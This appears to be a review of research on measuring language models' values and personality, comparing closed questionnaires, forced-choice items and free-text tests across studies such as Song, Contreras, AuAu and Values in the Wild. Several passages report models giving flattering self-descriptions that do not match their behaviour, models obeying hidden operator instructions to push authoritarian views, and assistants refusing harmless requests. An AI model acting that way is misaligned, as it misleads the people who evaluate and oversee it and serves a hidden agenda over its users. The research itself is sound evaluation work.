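Song and colleagues gave eight open-weight models a long and a short questionnaire on the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and security, and a long and a short one on the Big Five traits. They then built a second profile of each model without asking it about itself, using Value Portrait, a data set of 104 real queries with five possible replies each. Earlier ratings by 681 people had shown which replies appeal to people who hold a given value or have a given trait. Song and colleagues calculated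 the probability each model assigned to each reply and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each value and trait. Benevolence ranks above power in a model's profile if this average is higher for replies linked to benevolence than for replies linked to power.

The rank correlations below are averages over the eight models.

| | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
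| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. For values, the correlation between the long questionnaire and the reply probabilities was 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model.

The first row sets a generous benchmark, because a long questionnaire and a short one built on the same theory share much more than a response scale. The reply probabilities also have weaknesses, because Song and colleagues summed the log probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, which penalises long replies, and measured different values with different sets of queries. But the gap remained when they corrected for length. In the data from people, questionnaire scores did predict which replies a person would identify with, so the weak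 correlations in models aren't simply a result of comparing unrelated measures.

These figures can't show a format factor, because they are correlations across values within one model, and a factor consists of differences between models. If a model added a point to every rating, its ranking of the ten values and the correlation would stay the same, so the lean that Meyer and colleagues found wouldn't show up here. Conversely, if all eight models overstated their benevolence by the same amount on questionnaires, the correlations would fall, but this shift wouldn't be a factor because it wouldn't change the differences between models.

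Song and colleagues found a few common shifts. For all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism ranked lower in the reply probabilities than in the long values questionnaire. Most of the other values moved in different directions for different models. Eight models are too few to look for a shared factor by correlating these shifts across models.

The study is more useful for explaining why questionnaire answers are consistent with one another. Song and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's ratings depends on which trait the statement is about. For the long personality questionnaire, trait explained 49 per cent of the variation, against 9 per cent when statements were grouped at random. In the reply probabilities, grouping by trait explained no more than random grouping did.

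Their explanation is that models can identify what a statement measures. A statement about having "a forgiving nature" is easily linked to agreeableness, but a reply to somebody who is unsure about inviting a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing is not. When models were asked whether an item measured a given value or trait, their average scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the queries and replies, where 1 is perfect. A model that can identify a statement as a measure of agreeableness can give the same flattering answer each time, even if it has no stable disposition to be agreeable.

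Song and colleagues tested this by rewriting all 84 statements in the two long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The rating scale and the direction of scoring stayed the same. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation that depends on the trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53 to 43 per cent, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, which could be chance.

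The rewriting only partly worked, because the models still recognised most of the traits. The new statements could also be worse measures of the traits. For example, someone who keeps talking after everyone else has finished may be inconsiderate as well as talkative. But worse measures should agree less with other evidence, and the rewritten questionnaires agreed more with the reply probabilities than the originals did.

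Training as an assistant seems to strengthen the effect. Across four pairs of models from before and after this training, the average share for the original values questionnaire rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share for the rewritten statements stayed at 45 per cent. When a model played a person of a given age, sex, education or political leaning, its questionnaire answers mostly shifted in the same direction as those of real people in that group. Its reply probabilities also shifted, but in directions unrelated to the human shifts.

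The rewriting experiment is the most important evidence about the format factor. It changed how obvious each statement's purpose was but kept the scale the same, so an effect of the scale alone should have survived.

### Reliable self-descriptions that don't match behaviour

Contreras (2026) compares models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies used questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour could simply mean that human traits don't describe language models well. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement about itself on a five-point scale. In the other 60, it reads a scenario and selects which of four responses it would be most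 likely to give.

The 25 models came from 17 developers and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the ratings produced five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were excellent by the usual standards. Each had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and nearly the same factors appeared in both halves of the data.

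To see whether the self-descriptions were accurate, Contreras sent each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, five times each, which gave 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the five traits, and three judge models rated all 2,500. The correlations are across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
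| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well about how the tested models behave, but the tested models' ratings of themselves matched neither. Guardedness is the clearest example, because people rated it more reliably than any other trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people found it far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

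Noise in the human ratings explains only a little of the gap. Given how reliable those ratings were, even a perfect self-description would have correlated with them at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. After correcting for this, Contreras still found correlations between −0.18 and 0.26 for four of the five traits. The corrected correlation for verbosity was 0.71, but the uncorrected 0.40 isn't statistically significant, and models that described themselves as verbose didn't write noticeably longer replies (the correlation with word count was 0.12). The test also used only twenty requests, four for each trait, which is a small sample of behaviour.

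The 0.53 for responsiveness suggests another problem. On this trait, the self-descriptions matched the judge models better than people, even after Contreras adjusted for length and formatting. This is one significant result among five traits, so it may be chance. If it is real, judge models and the models they judge share a standard for how a good assistant sounds, so a free-text test scored by a judge model isn't fully independent of a questionnaire.

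The ratings contain large, stable differences between models that have little to do with how people see the models behave. In the variance model, this looks like a lot of format variance and little trait variance. This doesn't imply a single format factor, because that would require the five self-reported traits to rise and fall together, and they don't do so in any simple way.

Responsiveness and boldness correlated at −0.63, deference and guardedness at −0.64, and responsiveness and deference at 0.43. If a single factor were behind all these correlations, each would be the product of two weights, and the remaining correlation between boldness and guardedness would have to be

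(−0.63 × −0.64) ÷ 0.43 = 0.94.

It was no larger than 0.28. This counts against one dominant factor, but less than it seems to, because Contreras kept only statements that belonged clearly to one factor. That selection would have removed many of the statements that a common factor affected most.

The lean toward agreeing is weaker here than in the study by Meyer and colleagues. The final boldness and verbosity scales contain few statements that run against the trait, so a strong lean should have produced a clear positive correlation between the two scales, but that correlation was also at most 0.28 in absolute value. These models still had some lean, though. When Contreras gave them a 44-statement version of the BFI, alpha was 0.93 for the extraversion statements that run with the trait but only 0.17 for all the extraversion statements together. Contreras attributes the drop to acquiescence.

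### Two closed formats that disagree

The most direct evidence on whether closed-format tests share a factor comes from a short passage in Contreras's appendix. The items covered twelve candidate traits, each with 20 statements to rate and five scenarios. Contreras correlated the statement and scenario scores across models for each trait, and the average correlation was −0.067. A model that rated itself as cautious was no more likely than any other to select the cautious response in a scenario.

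Both formats are closed, and in both the model describes what it would do. If closed formats shared a strong factor, models that scored high in one should also have scored high in the other, even if the trait had no effect on scores. In the earlier worked example, the trait accounts for 0.3 of the variance and the format for 0.4, so two formats that shared half their format variance would correlate at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A correlation near zero suggests that any such factor is weak, and that the two formats measure little of the same trait.

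Contreras's design controls for two obvious sources of a positive correlation. About half of the statements run against the trait, which cancels most of any lean toward agreeing or disagreeing, and the scenarios' options appeared in random order, which cancels a preference for a position. The comparison therefore can't show whether closed tests without these controls would correlate. It does test for subtler influences, such as a habit of choosing the most admirable-sounding answer, and shows no sign that these carry over from one format to the other.

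Could five scenarios be too few to show the factor? Asking each one 30 times removes most of the randomness in a model's answers, but five particular situations can still be a poor sample of all the situations that call for caution. Suppose two scenarios for the same trait correlate at only 0.1. Five of them then have a reliability of

5 × 0.1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.36.

If the 20 ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(0.36 × 0.8), or about 0.54. A true correlation of 0.5 would then be observed as 0.27. Short scales would weaken the observed correlation but not remove it.

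A strong factor would also have made the scores more reliable. If it accounted for 0.4 of the variance in every scenario and pushed every score the same way, the scenarios would correlate with each other at 0.4 or more, and a scale of five scenarios would have a reliability of at least 0.77. Low reliability would therefore suggest that there was no strong factor. A weak factor is harder to rule out. With 25 models, the correlation for a single trait is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. Averaging over twelve traits narrows this margin, but the traits overlap. If they amount to five independent traits, the margin is about 0.18, and the true average correlation could be slightly above 0.1 before any correction for short scales.

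### One component behind 45 questionnaires

The case for a shared factor looks much better in *The Pinocchio Dimension*, by Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026). They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including anxiety, mental imagery, religion and authoritarianism. They calculated each model's score on the first factor of each questionnaire, then looked for structure across the 45 sets of scores.

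The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance and the second for 12.0. Random scores for 50 models on 45 questionnaires would give a first component of about 8 per cent. A first component of 47 per cent requires an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of questionnaires, ignoring signs, which is high for subjects as different as sexism and daydreaming.

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experiences. Models at the high end tended to agree with statements such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming". To check this interpretation, the researchers had three psychology students rate 300 of the statements without seeing the models' answers. Statements about inner life tended to go with the high end of the component (a correlation of 0.23), but statements that make the respondent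 look good tended to go with the low end, and this link was stronger (−0.39). Both links remained when the researchers analysed all six kinds of rating together, although the ratings explained only 22 per cent of the differences between statements. High-scoring models therefore seem more willing both to claim feelings and to admit faults.

A general tendency to agree with statements may also be part of this factor. The researchers describe the low end as outward, reactive behaviour, but nine of the fifteen statements closest to that end come from one questionnaire, the Behavioral Inhibition/Activation Scale. One of them, "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", sounds like an inner experience, and another is about finding time for a haircut. On the published scale, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the study correlated the raw numbers from that scale, models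 at the high end were agreeing with these statements too. The contrast between experience and reaction would then partly reflect how the questionnaire numbers its answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because high-scoring models also tended to reject statements about staying calm, pausing before reacting and remaining in control.

A tendency to give high ratings could produce such a component by itself if it dominated each questionnaire's first factor. Plisiecki and colleagues checked for acquiescence and found that high-scoring models gave higher ratings mainly on statements about experience. That rules out a uniform tendency, but the tendency might be strongest on statements where a model has no facts about itself to report, such as those about its body or dreams.

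One of the 45 questionnaires could serve as a control, because its eight statements use the invented word "gavagai" in place of "intelligence". In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) gave such statements to 610 people to find out why nonsense items can have excellent statistical properties. They found that 81.3 per cent had given the word a meaning, and that these people's answers had a very different structure from the others'. If models' scores on this questionnaire closely followed the first component, something other than experience would have to be involved, though models may also give the word a meaning of their own.

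The study cannot directly separate format from trait, because the models answered every statement with a single number and there was no free-text condition for comparison. The researchers did, however, try a different prompt that asked the models to answer from whatever in their own functioning came closest to the human experience in question. With this prompt, the first component accounted for 41.3 per cent of the variance, and the ranking of models on a related score correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking from the original prompt.

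In a third version, the models had to answer as a typical person would, and their answers to some statements differed far less. For the statement about being able to picture a remembered scene, the variance between models was 13.5 times as large when they answered as themselves. The response format was the same in all three versions, so it can't explain these changes by itself. Much of the difference between the models depends on whom they take the question to be about.

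### Forced choice, closed format or self-report?

The lean on rating scales comes closest to being a demonstrated format factor. It differs between models, depends little on what the statements say, and makes unbalanced tests look reliable. Full proof would also require showing that a model's lean on one trait predicts its lean on others, which is very likely. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models, which lean less.

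The data mostly count against a strong factor common to all closed formats. The 47.1 per cent figure could reflect such a factor or, equally well, a difference in how models describe themselves, and the changes between prompts fit the second explanation better. The near-zero correlation between ratings and scenarios is hard to reconcile with a strong factor but is compatible with a weak one.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of forced choice. Contreras's statements and the BFI both have a neutral midpoint, while the Schwartz questionnaires that Song and colleagues used have six points and no midpoint. No study compared versions of the same test with and without a midpoint to see whether unrelated traits were more closely correlated without it. It would therefore be wrong to call what these studies found a "forced-choice factor", even if such a factor exists.

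"Self-report" is a better label. Consistency fell when Song and colleagues disguised what the statements measured, and the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found changed with the identity that the prompt suggested. Both effects concern how a model describes itself, and both occurred without a change of scale. But self-report isn't a single source either. In Contreras's scenarios, models also say what they would do, but the scenarios ranked the models quite differently from the ratings. And the habit of choosing "B" in a lottery involves no self-description.

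However, these studies nearly always changed both the format and the subject. Their questionnaires are closed and ask the model about itself, while the replies they compare them with are ordinary text about something else. Contreras acknowledges that the gap might come from the format rather than from self-description. To help separate the two, researchers could ask each model to write a paragraph about how cautious it is, have people rate the paragraph, and compare the rating with the model's questionnaire score and its behaviour. The questionnaires' shared factor comes from self-report if the ratings agree with the questionnaire scores, and from the closed format if they agree with the behaviour.

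## Which format better reflects what a model does in use?

Open-ended tests probably better reflect what a model writes for people, though the evidence comes from only a few models. When a model has to choose an action, a forced-choice test may do about as well if it describes a concrete situation. The question's topic and the surrounding task seem to matter at least as much as the response format.

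### What counts as use

The test format that better matches use depends on the task. A chatbot asked whether to report a colleague, or asked for a speech about housing, answers in free text and has room to hedge. A model that grades exams has to return a mark, and an agent (a model that carries out a task in steps, using software tools) can discuss three possible next steps but usually has to take one. Some products combine free text with a decision. For example, an assistant that handles refunds approves or rejects the claim, then writes the email explaining why.

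Predicting what a model will do is also easier than showing what it pursues. If a model's questionnaire answers and its essays both favour protecting forests, the questionnaire predicts the essays. But the model may only be repeating the view found in most texts about forests. To conclude that it pursues this goal, researchers would want to see it favour protecting forests across different tasks, when doing so means giving up something else, and when nobody has raised the subject. Most studies that compare tests with behaviour deal only with prediction.

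### One trait, four tests

The most direct comparison of formats is the benchmark *AuAu*. Einwiller and colleagues used it to test 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes, meaning support for harming people when an authority approves it, submission to authority, and strong attachment to conventional norms.

To approximate real use, the researchers sent each model 1,000 writing requests from *IssueBench*, such as a request for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. None of the requests demanded a viewpoint. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 flagged any text that expressed an authoritarian attitude without enough criticism. The researchers then checked how well three other tests predicted each model's share of flagged texts. The correlations cover 14 models, because the researchers left out three versions of Olmo 3 from earlier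 stages of its training.

| Test | What the model did | Who scored it | Correlation with the writing task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questionnaire | Rated statements from 15 published scales | No judge needed | 0.01 (−0.47 to 0.61) |
| Open questionnaire | Reasoned about the same statements in free text | Three judge models, which had to agree | 0.65 (0.02 to 0.91) |
| Vignettes | Chose one of five actions in each of 120 scenarios | No judge needed | 0.56 (−0.05 to 0.86) |

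Taken at face value, the closed questionnaire predicts nothing, while the open one accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in the writing task. The intervals overlap a great deal, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is real, so the difference needs its own test. Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)),

turns the two correlations into 0.775 and 0.010. With 14 models, each has a standard error of 1 ÷ √11, or about 0.30. If models' closed and open scores are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(0.30² + 0.30²), or about 0.43, and the difference of 0.765 is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error shrinks and the difference comes to about 2.5 standard errors. The gap is therefore probably real, but 14 models can't settle the matter,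 and this rough calculation ignores the judges' mistakes.

The open questionnaire also has an advantage unrelated to values, because both it and the writing task use free text and a judge from the Gemma family (Gemma 4 was one of the three judges). If Gemma wrongly scores one model's style as authoritarian, that model's score rises on both tests. If such shared effects accounted for a fifth of the variance in each set of scores, they would add 0.2 to the correlation, and only 0.45 of the 0.65 would come from the trait. Requiring all three judges to agree reduces Gemma's influence but doesn't remove it. Correcting for the judges' error rates doesn't help either, because the researchers applied the same rates to every model, which leaves the correlations unchanged.

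A few models may also account for much of the result. On the open questionnaire, Russia's GigaChat gave authoritarian answers 79.0 per cent of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast 52.4 per cent and EuroLLM 52.1 per cent. The other eleven models ranged from 15.1 to 40.0 per cent. The researchers also describe these three models as more authoritarian overall than the rest.

The vignette result is more interesting because the vignettes predicted the writing task almost as well as the open questionnaire did, despite using a closed format and no judge. Neither shared free text nor a shared judge can explain that. (The five actions include a middle one, so this isn't strictly forced choice.) The only format that failed paired abstract statements with fixed options. Perhaps a model can give a stock answer to a general statement when it only has to supply a number, but has to do more when it writes out its reasoning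 or decides about a particular case. The open questionnaire included an instruction to reason step by step, so the reasoning may have made the difference rather than the free text itself.

None of the tests came close to matching the level of authoritarianism in the writing task. Models gave authoritarian answers to at least 15 per cent of the open questionnaire, but their rates in the writing task ran from about 1 to 7.7 per cent. The rates may have dropped partly because a request for a policy statement leaves little room for authoritarian views, though restricting the comparison to riskier requests made no consistent difference. When the researchers combined all three tests to predict the rate for a model they had left out, the prediction explained 35 per cent of the variation (interval −11 to 67) and missed by 1.3 percentage points, which is a large error when the rates span less than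 seven points. They conclude that anyone who needs precision has to run the realistic test, and these figures support that conclusion.

Another part of the study arguably supports the open questionnaire better than the correlation does. The researchers gave every model a hidden instruction to push authoritarian views, as a malicious operator might. Scores on the open questionnaire rose for 15 of the 17 models, all except Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5. Those two were also the only models that didn't change in the writing task. The chance that two randomly chosen pairs of the 17 models would match is 1 in 136. But this shows that the open questionnaire can detect which models obey such an instruction, which is easier than detecting small differences in their default attitudes.

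### When the formats match and the test still fails

A closed questionnaire can fail to predict a model's decisions even when those decisions are also closed. Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on a racism questionnaire with their housing recommendations. Each model saw pairs of users who differed only in race and picked neighbourhoods for them from a fixed list of 20 in each city. They measured racism in the recommendations by how much better off the neighbourhoods picked for white users were. Models with lower racism scores on the questionnaire tended to favour white users more, and larger models often did better on the questionnaire but worse in the recommendations than smaller models from the same family.

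Their sexism questionnaire did no better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its reference letters for women emphasised qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit", which research has linked to worse hiring chances. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't, or that the rating scale may distort the answers. The housing result favours the first explanation, because the models chose from a list in both the questionnaire and the task. The measures of behaviour also have weaknesses. Counting warm words in a letter captures a pattern that could harm an applicant, but the pattern may not come from the hostility or condescension that the questionnaire is meant to measure.

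The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that values measured by questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended interactions, and Contreras found a similar gap between models' self-descriptions and their replies. Neither result shows what an open-ended test would have predicted.

*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses free text to predict how models perform on a task that has right and wrong answers. In its method, DOVE, a model writes essays or blog posts on subjects such as the role of money in people's lives. Another model then identifies the values in each text and matches them to a list of value codes, such as "filial devotion" or "personal autonomy". DOVE compares the results with texts by human writers from South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. The score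 depends on how much of the model's mix of values would have to change, and by how much, to match the mix in a country's texts.

The researchers correlated these scores with how well 12 models recognised culturally harmful content, such as hate speech, in five data sets. They did the same for five existing tests of cultural values and norms.

| Test | What the model produces | Average correlation |
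|---|---|---|
| DOVE | Essays and blog posts | 0.32 |
| CDEval | Choices between options | 0.24 |
| World Values Survey | Survey answers | 0.16 |
| NormAd | Judgements of whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.01 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey answers | −0.13 |
| NaVAB | Short free answers | −0.21 |

Free text alone can't explain DOVE's lead, because the best and worst results both come from free text. The scoring also matters a great deal. When Lee and colleagues scored the essays with a simpler measure of similarity, the correlation fell to 0.13, lower than for two of the closed tests. When they compared the texts directly, without identifying values first, it fell to 0.05. A researcher who codes essays crudely may therefore learn less than one who uses a questionnaire.

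Even the correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between models, and with 12 models the lead of 0.08 over CDEval could easily be due to chance. Recognising hate speech takes skill as well as values, so a more capable model might be better both at this and at imitating a country's essays. DOVE's average correlation with the other five tests was just 0.06. Lee and colleagues consider this acceptable, but such weak agreement makes it hard to believe that all six tests measure the same thing.

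### Political slant in drafts

Political studies suggest that the two formats agree on the broad direction of a model's slant. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four measures, three of them based on free text. Rozado counted how often models used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, and had GPT-4o mini label the models' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right and rate the tone of their comments on 290 public figures. The fourth measure averaged the results of three political orientation tests, including the Political Compass Test. All four placed the typical chat model left of centre.

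This agreement is weak evidence that questionnaires can replace free text. If nearly every model leans left, all measures that detect the lean will show the same direction, even if they rank the models differently. The measures also differed on base models, which the orientation tests put near the centre and the free-text measures put slightly to the left. Rozado suspects that these models' incoherent answers added noise to the tests.

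Rozado standardised the four results and averaged them into one ranking, so the orientation tests received a quarter of the weight and the free-text measures three quarters. The three free-text measures overlap, however, because two of them analyse the same policy recommendations and two use labels from GPT-4o mini. They can therefore share errors, as questionnaires can. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

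Developers have moved to free text for their own political tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rejects multiple choice because such questions cover only a small part of everyday use. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies for five faults, including giving a personal opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI's models stayed close to neutral on calm prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal prompts having the strongest effect.

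OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses on topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. If one response in a thousand were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that one political response in ten was biased. The estimate shows how rarely users encounter political bias, but readers can't work out how the model handles politics without knowing what share of responses are political.

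A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests for help, for example with a persuasive essay, written from opposite political sides. A model scores well if both sides get help of similar depth and quality. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 and 94 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 per cent of a sample. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85 per cent of the time. The ranking is of limited use now because all these models have since had successors, and some ran with their usual system prompts while others had none.

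Neither company tested a forced-choice version of the same questions. Their tests also measure something other than political leaning, since a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still choose the left-wing answer to every item on a questionnaire. It would pass Anthropic's test and land on the far left of the Political Compass, and both results would be correct. Someone who wants help drafting an essay will care more about the Anthropic result, while the Political Compass result will matter more to someone who asks a model to choose between two policies. Anthropic warns that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

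### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Claude expressed in people's conversations with it. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. They then used Claude models to list the values that the assistant's replies stated or implied. Human reviewers accepted 98.8 per cent of the extracted values in a sample.

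The list contained 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4 per cent of conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Practical and epistemic values (those concerned with knowledge, such as accuracy) made up more than half of all mentions. Other values depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

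Questionnaires built for people rarely cover analytical values such as logical coherence. A survey about power, tradition and pleasure may therefore miss most of the values an assistant expresses when people use it, and letting the model answer in free text wouldn't fix that.

But how often a value appears doesn't show how much weight it has. Helpfulness is common because people mostly ask for help, and its frequency can't show whether a model would choose it over honesty. Some of the values Claude expresses also come from the user. When a user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one 20.1 per cent of the time if it supported the user and 1.2 per cent of the time if it strongly resisted.

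Claude resisted strongly in only 3.0 per cent of conversations, often when users wanted harmful or explicit content. It stated its values more openly, especially those about ethics and knowledge, when it resisted or offered another perspective. In such cases a model has to either provide what the user wants or withhold it. Ordinary conversation therefore includes some forced choices, which an average over thousands of friendly exchanges would obscure.

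Huang and colleagues used Claude to label the values in Claude's own conversations, which may bias the results toward values that Claude's training emphasises. Most of the conversations come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old. The researchers also had no questionnaire scores to compare with the conversations. Their data don't yet show which format better reflects what a model does in use, but could serve as a standard for testing both.

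### The case for forced choice

Models learn in training to hedge when asked for their opinion, so open questions may hide leanings that a choice between two options would reveal. Jee and Shaw (2026) give this reason for using forced choice in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, a study of taste in films. Eight models each made 20,000 comparisons between pairs of films from a list of 200, answering only "A" or "B". Every model favoured films that critics admired but few people had seen over box-office hits without critical standing, choosing them between 65.6 and 87.8 per cent of the time. The larger model in each family chose them more often.

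These choices were consistent. Five separate runs gave similar rankings for each model, with average correlations from 0.83 to 0.93. Circular preferences appeared in 3.8 to 12.7 per cent of the triples of films, against 25 per cent for random choices. For the four larger models, the rankings also changed little when the question asked which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. An essay that praised both films would have hidden these preferences. The study shows that forced choice can find a stable pattern, but it had no open-ended condition, so it doesn't show how much the models would have hedged.

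That pattern predicted the model's recommendations poorly. When Jee and Shaw asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the new ranking correlated with the others at only 0.26 to 0.31 on average. Both questions were forced choices between the same films, so the response format can't explain the difference. A critic who loves slow Japanese dramas may still recommend a comedy to a stranger, so the low correlation doesn't make the original preference false. But people usually want recommendations from an assistant. The link between pairwise preferences and refusals remains largely untested.

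Forced choice also takes little compute and makes models easy to compare. Jee and Shaw's 160,000 comparisons each needed a one-letter answer and no judge. In *AuAu*, the closed questionnaire gave much more precise scores than the open one. Its intervals spanned a few percentage points, while the open questionnaire's could span 50 or more. Yet the closed scores had no visible relation to what models wrote. Precision and low compute are good reasons to use closed tests to track one model across versions, but only after somebody has shown that the scores predict something.

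The best argument for forced choice is that some deployed systems have to make such choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising items, than when it was creative. They also preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. An agent that picks jobs from a queue makes similar choices, so this test reflects its use better than an essay about its favourite kind of work would.

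Many agents have a third option, such as asking the user or passing the case to a person, and a test of such an agent should include it. Mahajan and colleagues found that allowing neutral answers could change how well stated values matched choices in dilemmas, so leaving out an option that the real system has could also mislead. A strict forced choice suits only uses in which the model can't decline.

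### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

A model can choose consistently and still not work towards what it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, compared pairs of outcomes involving religion, animals, countries and policy. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. But the study reports that these preferences failed to work as incentives for the models' behaviour. The high accuracy shows reliability within the test, since one set of pairwise answers predicts another.

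The same problem can arise when both the test and the behaviour involve decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard one-off decision tasks from economics and psychology with games in which a model must weigh several aims at once. One estimated preference was high for every model in the one-off tasks and much lower in the games. Concern about unequal payoffs was close to zero in both. A model may give up something for a good cause when that is the only trade-off in a question, but not when other aims compete with it.

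Values can also affect behaviour when nobody asks about them. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models an agentic task that led to a donation and found that how long they persisted depended on the recipient. This doesn't contradict the other two results, since the tasks and the outcomes differed. The finding comes closer than any questionnaire answer to showing what a model pursues, because it is based on the model's effort rather than its statements.

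A single ranking may be the wrong way to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare items, including jokes and moral dilemmas. No single scale of utilities, however noisy, could explain the models' circular choices (such as A over B, B over C and C over A), even after the researchers controlled for wording, order and labels. A mixture of several rankings predicted new choices better. If a model switches between rankings, a forced-choice scale gives an average of them, which may differ from the ranking that matters in a given use.

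*Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that some of this instability is a sign of competence, because people also express different values in different settings. It proposes a measure called persistence, which divides how far preferences shift between meaningfully different contexts by how far they shift under trivial changes such as rewording. A ratio near 1 would suggest that the model is merely sensitive to prompts, while a much higher ratio would suggest that it adapts to the situation.

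If we measure a shift in rankings as one minus the correlation, rewording the question about taste in the film study shifted the models' rankings by roughly 0.15, and asking for recommendations instead shifted them by roughly 0.71, nearly five times as much. By this measure, the models' answers were fairly consistent across rewordings but depended on the task, so the way to find out which films a model will recommend is to ask it for recommendations.
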